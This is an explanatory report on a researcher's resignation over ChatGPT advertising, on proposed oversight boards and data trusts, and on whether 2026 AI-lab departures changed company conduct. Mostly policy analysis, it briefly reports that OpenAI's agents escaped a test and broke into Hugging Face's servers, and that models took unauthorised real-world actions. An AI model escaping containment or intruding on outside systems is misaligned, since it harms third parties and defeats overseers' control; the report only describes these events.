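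The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 reform that freed newly formed stock corporations, but not existing ones, from giving workers a third of board seats. Companies with worker directors invested more, if anything, and paid about the same wages. Opponents of this arrangement, known as co-determination, have long warned that it would deter investment, so the finding weakens one argument against giving outsiders seats on a board. The similar wages also suggest that a minority of seats may not change much for the people represented.

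Volkswagen, one of Hitzig's examples, shows another limit of board representation. Workers held half the seats on its supervisory board while the company sold millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. American researchers and regulators exposed the cheating. Worker directors have some interest in the company's sales, while the drivers and the people breathing the fumes had no seats. ChatGPT's users would be more like those drivers than the workers.

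Germany's works councils, which Hitzig doesn't mention, may be a better model. Employees elect these councils to represent them, separately from any seats on the supervisory board. An employer generally can't introduce software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance until the council agrees or an arbitration panel settles the dispute. If the software uses AI, the law also treats an outside expert as necessary, and the employer pays. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) advises companies to work out early whether they need to involve the council. Works councils give the people whose data is at stake a say over a particular system before it goes live, which is very close to what Hitzig wants for ads.

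Employees are much easier to represent than users, though. A few thousand people in one factory can organise, and they know a lot about the company because they work there. Fewer than 700,000 of Facebook's roughly one billion users voted in its last policy ballot. OpenAI could instead choose users at random, as courts choose jurors, and pay them to spend several weeks learning how the ad system works. A small, well-informed panel may represent users better than a large vote that hardly anyone notices. Similarly, the slides that Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung (2026) published for a report on democratic technology companies measure participation by people's influence on the outcome as well as by how many take part.

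### Lessons from Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's board began taking cases in 2020. It reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep particular posts, and Meta must carry out its rulings unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer publicly but doesn't have to adopt.

In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also made a nonbinding recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him.

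Meta has generally complied with its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. Gizmodo's claim that Meta "routinely ignored and flouted" the board is closer to the truth on policy. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its American fact-checking programme, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily. A similar board at OpenAI could rule on individual badly placed ads while the company alone decided whether to use past chats at all.

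The board also had trouble getting information from Meta. In 2021 it concluded that Meta had not been "fully forthcoming" about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal. The board had asked about the system, but learned its scale from press reports based on leaked documents. A board overseeing ads would depend even more on the company, because only OpenAI can see why its system chose an ad, whereas anyone can read a disputed post.

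| | German supervisory board | Meta's Oversight Board | Hitzig's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | Shareholders and employees elect them | Trustees, on the board's advice; Meta chose the first co-chairs | Not specified |
| Who pays | The company | Meta, through a trust | Not specified |
| What is binding | Appointing managers and approving some major decisions | Rulings on particular posts | Rules on chat data, policy changes and notices to users |
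| What members see | Managers' reports and the company's books | Mostly what Meta supplies | Not specified |

The success of such a board would depend on how the gaps in the last column are filled. Meta committed $280 million to the trust between 2019 and 2022, which gave the board some security because the company couldn't simply stop paying members after a ruling it disliked. But Meta still decides whether to add more. A fee fixed by law would make an OpenAI board's funding more secure. Members would also need the right to inspect the ad system's signals and test results with their own engineers, instead of waiting for a summary.

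OpenAI has accepted binding oversight before. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee under its nonprofit could halt the release of a model. The committee's members come from the nonprofit's board, and they oversee safety, not advertising. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Democratic by design* argues that power at OpenAI now lies largely with executives and a major investor. Still, the agreement shows that the company will write a veto into its structure when officials can hold up something it wants.

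### Putting the data in a trust or cooperative

A data trust gives independent trustees control over people's data and a legal duty to act in those people's interests. In a data cooperative, the people themselves are members and vote on how to use the data. Hitzig's example is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015 for health data.

Suppose a woman with hay fever keeps her symptoms and medical records in an encrypted account at MIDATA, a cooperative whose members elect its ethics board and vote on its policies at a general assembly. A university asks to study her data. The ethics board reviews the request, and if it approves, she can still refuse. She loses nothing by refusing, because she doesn't depend on the researchers for anything.

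MIDATA is tiny compared with ChatGPT. One of its best-known projects, a pollen-allergy app launched with Bern's university hospital in 2018, attracted several thousand users. ChatGPT has well over 100,000 times as many, and in July 2025 they were sending roughly 30,000 messages a second. People could not approve each use of their chats the way MIDATA's members approve each study. A trust for ChatGPT would have to set standing rules, such as allowing ads based on shopping questions but not on anything about health, debt or grief.

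A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI needs the chats to run the service. MIDATA can keep a medical record locked away until a researcher asks for it, but ChatGPT has to read a conversation to answer it. OpenAI would therefore keep the chats, and the trust would control only their other uses. Each time the ad system requested data from a past chat, the request would go through a checkpoint that applied the trust's rules and kept a record. That is technically possible, since OpenAI already separates its ad system from the model that writes answers. But OpenAI would run the computers on both sides of the checkpoint, so the trust would still need auditors.

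A cooperative that people joined voluntarily would also have little bargaining power. At the latest run rate, ads bring in about $2.50 a year per weekly user. If a million people joined and threatened to withdraw their chats from advertising, they would put about $2.5 million a year at risk, or less than a tenth of 1 per cent of OpenAI's ad income. A trust that covered every user by default would have leverage, but it would need a law or OpenAI's consent.

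Legal scholars have debated the duty behind this idea for years. Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that hold sensitive data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care and loyalty like those of a doctor or lawyer. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied that a company that depends on targeted ads can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. A trust avoids that conflict because it has no shareholders, but the conflict would return if the trust took a share of ad income to cover its costs.

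Economists have found a reason to prefer collective control to individual consent. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showed that one person's data often reveals something about other people, so a market in which everyone decides alone can lead to too much sharing. A man who tells ChatGPT about his divorce also describes his wife. A cooperative could set a rule that protects her even if he would have agreed to share the data, but she would have a vote only if she were also a member.

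SiliconANGLE called this proposal "perhaps wishful thinking", which seems fair for a cooperative that holds and manages every chat. A trust with authority only over advertising is more realistic, but in practice it would do much the same job as the board Hitzig proposed, with a stronger legal duty to users.

### Which of them OpenAI might accept

| | Business surcharge | Oversight board | Data trust or cooperative |
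|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation risk | Falls only if OpenAI limits personalised ads in return | Falls if members can inspect the system and veto changes | Could fall most, if it covers every user |
| Free access | The surcharge pays for it | Ads still pay for it | Ads still pay for it, with less data |
| Cost | About 15% of business bills in the example | Probably tens of millions of dollars a year, plus lost ad income | Similar, plus new technical controls |
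| OpenAI's incentive to accept | Weak unless rivals pay too | Weak unless officials press for it | Very weak |

OpenAI's incentive to accept any of the three alternatives is probably shrinking. It has hired people from Meta and cut prices to attract advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*. The more it spends on its ad business, the more it would lose from a veto over its data. A board could still benefit OpenAI if it reassured users and business customers, but a weak board that looked independent would provide most of that benefit.

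No AI company or government appears to have adopted any of the three as Hitzig described them. The EU has come closest to parts of them. Its Digital Services Act will require outside audits of ChatGPT but won't give the auditors a veto. Its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, set rules for data cooperatives but didn't require companies such as OpenAI to deal with them. In the United States, the most likely route to a binding board may be a settlement with the state attorneys general now investigating OpenAI. The FTC used a settlement in 2019 to make Facebook accept a privacy committee.

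Hitzig suggested combining parts of her proposals, and a combination looks much more affordable. OpenAI could keep contextual ads but stop using past chats to target them. In the earlier auction example, this lowered the value of the ad space by 10 per cent, from $50 to $45 per thousand views. If the real loss were similar, it would be about $300 million a year at the latest run rate, which a 1.5 per cent surcharge on $20 billion of business sales would cover. A board would then have one clear rule to enforce. OpenAI is well placed to work out the real figure because its first ads in Europe didn't use past chats and its American ads did.

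## Did Hitzig's and other resignations of 2026 change what AI companies do?

Hitzig could not impose any of her alternatives on OpenAI, and by resigning she gave up whatever influence she had inside the company. No public evidence shows that her departure changed its advertising. The clearest case of departures changing an AI company's conduct came in 2024, when OpenAI dropped contract terms that had kept former employees from criticising it.

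### Who left, and why

News reports in February described a wave of resignations from AI companies. Manthorpe (2026) looked at them individually in *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?* and concluded that they had "little in common". The departures later in the year also had little in common.

| Person | Role | When | Reason given | Kind of departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
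| Zoë Hitzig | Researcher, OpenAI | February | OpenAI's advertising strategy | Protest |
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of the Safeguards Research team, Anthropic | February | Difficulty of acting on one's values | Unclear |
| Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba | Co-founders, xAI | February | None in detail | Unclear |
| Ryan Beiermeister | Safety executive, OpenAI | Reported in February | Disputed | Dismissal |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems, OpenAI | July | No stated disagreement; left during a reorganisation | Other |
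| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, OpenAI | July | No single reason | Other |
| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics, OpenAI | July | None | Unstated |
| Jacob Coxon | Researcher, Anthropic | September | The race to build superintelligence | Protest |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | Safety researchers, OpenAI | Reported in October | Disputed | Dismissal |

Only two of these twelve people, Hitzig and Coxon, clearly resigned in protest at what their employers were doing. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race.

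Reporters often paired Hitzig with Sharma because they left in the same week. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI. CNN (2026) quotes him on how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", but he didn't name a decision that Anthropic should have made differently. Anthropic thanked him for his research and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. Hitzig's proposals were specific enough for OpenAI to accept or reject, but even a sympathetic manager would struggle to act on a complaint as general as Sharma's.

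At xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, Wu and Ba posted farewells that Tech Brew (2026) called "amicable-sounding", though Elon Musk suggested he had pushed them out. Tech Brew still thought that so many prominent exits were a sign of a wider ethical problem in the industry. The number of exits is weak evidence of that, because it includes people who gave no ethical reason for leaving.

The reasons for OpenAI's summer departures also need careful interpretation. Heidecke left as the company merged its safety and research teams, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?*, found no stated disagreement over safety behind his exit. Achiam led a team promoting OpenAI's mission until the company disbanded it early in the year and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He said he had been considering leaving for a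 while and could now pursue the mission from outside. Bakalar declined to comment, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI模型安全引发担忧 AI伦理负责人离职* (凤凰网, 2026), and may have left because of a strong objection or simply because she wanted another job.

Henry Shevlin, who studies AI at the University of Cambridge, told Manthorpe that the February wave was partly an illusion, because departures from AI companies had become more newsworthy. He also thought that arguments inside the companies might be leading more worried employees to quit. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need resignation rates for safety staff and other staff over several years, which the companies do not publish.

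Two departures that were not protests may matter more for the ads. Fidji Simo, who announced the ads in January, stepped down in July for health reasons and stayed on as an adviser. Denise Dresser, the revenue chief who had contrasted OpenAI with the "attention economy", left in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). A source told Axios that the summer's executive exits were an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. Other people will now decide whether to keep the promises that Simo and Dresser explained to the public. Hitzig had doubted that OpenAI's good intentions would last, and such intentions can fade when the people who held them leave.

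### The October dismissals

OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni after an investigation into how they had handled confidential information. The company told The Wall Street Journal that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). It later called their conduct a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

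The three researchers answered with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The letter added that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests" of the company, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

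Both sides could be partly right. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer, and a company can enforce a real rule more readily against a critic. OpenAI hasn't published the rule it applied or described the information involved, so outsiders can't judge whether it would have treated anyone else the same way as the three.

The Beiermeister case poses the same difficulty. She had opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee and that the firing was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". Neither case is a resignation, so neither shows what happens when a critic chooses to leave. But both affect how risky it seems to criticise OpenAI while working there.

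### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). When someone leaves, the organisation loses a customer or an employee, but its managers don't learn from the departure what went wrong. They do learn this from complaints, which they can ignore if they expect the person to stay anyway. Loyal people try voice for longer before they leave.

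A resignation with a public explanation can influence a company by making it less attractive to employees, customers or investors, by prompting regulators to act, or by encouraging colleagues to speak out. But the person who leaves can no longer object in a meeting, read an internal test result or vote on a launch.

Suppose ten people at OpenAI review changes to ad targeting, and six of them oppose using chats about debt to choose later ads. If two of the six resign in protest and the company replaces them with supporters of the change, the group will favour it by six to four. Hirschman worried about this kind of loss because the people who care most about an organisation's quality may be among the first to leave when it declines.

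People who stay and object can lose influence too. Hirschman also wrote about American officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War but would not resign. Each could believe he was doing more good inside, while his colleagues learned to expect his objections and discount them. Hitzig hasn't said whether she raised her objections inside OpenAI before resigning, so it is impossible to tell how much influence she gave up by leaving.

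OpenAI's history suggests that a team can lose its influence when its leaders leave. The company dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, after both of its leaders left in May 2024. Its AGI Readiness team ended that October when its leader resigned, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Ramesh (2026), in *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure*, reports that Bakalar was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that a person familiar with her role said OpenAI had no plans to replace her directly.

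OpenAI replied that ethics does not belong to one person or team. Its research chief, Mark Chen, argued that merging safety with research would give safety staff an earlier say in decisions about models and launches. Critics think a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. Either view could be correct, but it is harder for outsiders to know who can say no when a company spreads responsibility widely.

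Tom Cunningham, an economist who wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* with Hitzig and others, left OpenAI before she did. In a parting message, he told colleagues that OpenAI's economic research team was starting to act like the company's propaganda arm. Soon afterwards, strategy chief Jason Kwon sent a memo saying that OpenAI should "build solutions" and not just publish research on "hard subjects", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, a summary of a WIRED report. Managers evidently took the subject seriously, but the memo defended the policy that Cunningham had criticised.

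### Did OpenAI change its ads after the essay?

OpenAI did not answer Manthorpe's request for comment on the resignations, and it has never publicly credited Hitzig with a change to its ads. It could still have responded to her resignation without saying so. The table lists the later decisions most relevant to what she wanted.

| OpenAI's decision after the essay | Did it move towards what she wanted? | Other likely reasons |
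|---|---|---|
| April: show ads to logged-out users and launch in more countries | No | Planned growth |
| April: let itself share limited data with marketing partners | No | Promotion of its own products |
| August: launch in Europe with contextual ads | Yes | European privacy law |
| November: bar ads from conversations that reveal personal vulnerability | Partly | Earlier promises to develop safeguards, a senator's letter, a state investigation |

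The November policy is the change Hitzig is most likely to have influenced, because its rule on vulnerability is close to her concern about intimate disclosures. But Senator Markey had asked OpenAI about ads and personal crises almost three weeks before her essay, and advertisers probably don't want their products beside a conversation about a death. The policy also relaxed the rule on health, and it gave no outsider the power to stop OpenAI from changing it again.

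Even if the essay made such a rule somewhat more likely, it probably didn't make the difference. If it never made the change less likely, the chance that it was decisive, given that the change happened, is:

(chance of the change with the essay − chance without it) ÷ chance with the essay

Suppose OpenAI had a 60 per cent chance of adopting the rule without the essay and a 70 per cent chance with it (both figures are invented). The chance that the essay was decisive would then be (0.7 − 0.6) ÷ 0.7, or about 14 per cent. A much higher figure would require evidence that OpenAI had not been planning the rule, such as an internal draft from January without it and a message proposing it after the essay.

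The rollout dates give little indication of whether Hitzig's resignation slowed OpenAI's advertising. The company began showing ads outside the United States about nine weeks after her essay, and no public schedule shows that it had planned to move faster. Its only known delay, in December 2025, came before she resigned.

There was also no visible change in how people used ChatGPT. Weekly users rose from about 800 million to 1.2 billion between February and early December, an average gain of roughly 1.3 million a day. If the essay had persuaded a million people to quit, growth at that rate would have replaced them in less than a day. OpenAI could look for a smaller dip in its own records, but the cause would be uncertain because Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, the start of ads in ChatGPT, the essay and the retirement of GPT-4o all fell within six days.

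Hitzig has so far affected coverage of OpenAI and its ads more clearly than the company's decisions. When OpenAI changed its privacy policy in April, for example, PPC Land compared the change with her warning. Her essay gave journalists a prediction to check, which could matter later if OpenAI weakens a promise and people remember it.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and safety, left OpenAI in April 2024. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

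The journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox on 17 May. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. On 22 May Piper published company documents that allowed such clawbacks and were signed by senior executives, including Altman. A day later OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and was releasing most of them from the promise not to criticise it. It also said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers.

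The link to the departures is strong because OpenAI changed the exact terms in question within a week of the first article, while its executives publicly discussed the criticism. It is hard to think of another reason for the timing. If, to use invented figures again, OpenAI had a 10 per cent chance of dropping the terms that month without the controversy and a 90 per cent chance with it, the chance that the controversy was decisive would be 89 per cent.

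Kokotajlo's resignation was only part of what worked. He also refused to sign, other people gave Piper documents, and she showed that the terms contradicted what the company was telling the public. The complaint also concerned current employees, who could expect to be asked to sign the same papers one day. OpenAI also gave up little, since it said it had never used the clawback. Hitzig, by contrast, asked OpenAI to give up control over a business that it hopes will earn $100 billion a year, and she had no hidden document that the company would have been unable to defend.

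Jan Leike, a leader of the Superalignment team, resigned in the same month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Eleven days later, OpenAI's board formed a safety committee that included Altman. The committee may have been a response to Leike, but it is much harder to say whether it fixed the problem he described. Resignations can probably make a company drop an embarrassing clause more easily than they can change its priorities.

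The 2024 retreat may have helped Hitzig indirectly, because a researcher who leaves OpenAI is now less likely to lose her savings for criticising it. This is a guess, since what Hitzig signed is not public, but it suggests that one person's departure can make it less risky for the next person to speak out.

### Recruits, customers and investors

A protest resignation could hurt a company most by discouraging talented people from joining. In June, four months after Hitzig left, Fortune (2026) described many researchers leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI evidently still attracted researchers, though the people most worried about advertising or safety, who would have challenged the company, may have stopped applying.

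Staff retention is similarly hard to interpret. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that half of OpenAI's AI safety staff had left within several months. If that is right, some departures may have encouraged others, or the same events may have led everyone to leave. Many people who left OpenAI in 2026 had no known objection to its conduct. Fortune (2026) lists the head of OpenAI's Sora video app, two other executives who announced their exits in the same month, and Barret Zoph, who had returned early in the year and left again after five months. So much turnover makes it difficult to isolate the effect of one protest.

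Customers could punish OpenAI by leaving, but Hitzig asked them to worry about ads that did not exist yet. Gizmodo thought her warning was sound but doubted that anyone was listening, because two decades of social media had left people resigned to losing their privacy. It noted that Anthropic's commercial against ads in chatbots had mostly confused viewers and ranked in the bottom 3 per cent of Super Bowl spots for likability. If an expensive commercial seen by a huge audience had so little effect, a newspaper essay was unlikely to make most users leave ChatGPT. However, the commercial's poor likability doesn't prove that viewers ignored its message.

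Investors have even less reason to respond to Hitzig, since they could read her prediction as a forecast of higher income. Her prediction is a reason not to invest only if broken promises are likely to bring large fines or drive away paying customers.

Coxon's resignation was a more direct test because it came just before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Nolan pointed out that the company would have to disclose its risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectus. Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record on 19 November, and the Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17 per cent on the first day. Coxon's warning may have lowered the price a little, but it didn't stop the sale. Some investors may even see a warning about dangerously powerful AI as a sign that the product works.

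### Colleagues who speak up

Coxon's case shows the effect on colleagues most clearly. Within two days of his post, two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with parts of it but kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan for aligning superintelligence, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

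This is close to what Hirschman meant by loyalty, since Hubinger defended his employer's efforts while making a damaging admission about the company. Coxon's exit prompted the statements, but staff were already willing to make them. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan attributes later pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to these growing concerns. The immediate reason was that models had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, so the staff letter was at most a contributing cause. Still, the public evidence that collective voice affects a company's conduct is stronger than the evidence that a single exit does.

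Hitzig's essay doesn't seem to have drawn similar public support from current OpenAI staff, possibly because its subject was commercial. Many researchers joined the company to work on the risks of powerful AI and may have seen ads as a smaller problem or somebody else's responsibility. Others may have agreed with Altman that ads were a fair exchange for free access.

After October, OpenAI's employees had a new reason to stay quiet. The three dismissed researchers feared that the company's statements about them had discouraged open disagreement over safety. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reported this "chilling" effect. OpenAI could have fired them for a legitimate reason and still frightened their colleagues, who don't know exactly what the rule forbids. Publishing the rule, with examples of what staff may tell an outside evaluator,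 would reduce that fear even if OpenAI never reinstated anyone.

### Regulators, whistleblowers and auditors

In June, 42 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a subpoena that covered some of the issues Hitzig had raised four months earlier. But The Next Web reports that it came shortly after OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, and the attorneys general were also concerned about harm to users. Nothing public connects their decision to her essay. A citation of her essay in the subpoena, or a request for her testimony, would be much better evidence of a link than the timing.

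California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. The governor signed it in September 2025, so none of the 2026 departures could have influenced it. Two events in 2024 are more plausible influences. In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. That summer, California lawmakers also passed an earlier AI bill with whistleblower protections, but the governor vetoed it.

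SB 53 would have done little for Hitzig. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

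An ad that exploits someone's grief falls far below that threshold, and a newspaper is not on the list of recipients. An employee who told a regulator that OpenAI was breaking consumer-protection law could rely on older California rules against retaliation, but Hitzig was warning about future practices that might be legal. The three safety researchers may not have been covered either if the dispute was only about what they told METR, because METR is a private nonprofit, not a public authority.

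The 2026 departures could have influenced the companies' commitments to outside auditors, which came later. Reuters reported on 3 December that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. They had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September. Coxon resigned three weeks before the accord, and news of OpenAI's dismissals broke two days after it.

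Given those dates, Coxon's resignation may have added to the pressure, but a more obvious cause is the Hugging Face break-in, which had already led OpenAI to bring in METR. Illinois had also passed a law in July that will require annual independent audits from 2028. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, says OpenAI had meanwhile tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in other states, including Massachusetts. If he is right, the company preferred voluntary audits to ones required by a state.

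Korbak, Wang and Balesni had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors into the company. The December deadline partly meets that request, although nobody has shown that their letter prompted it. The commitments concern the safety of AI systems, so the auditors will probably not examine how OpenAI uses past chats to choose ads.
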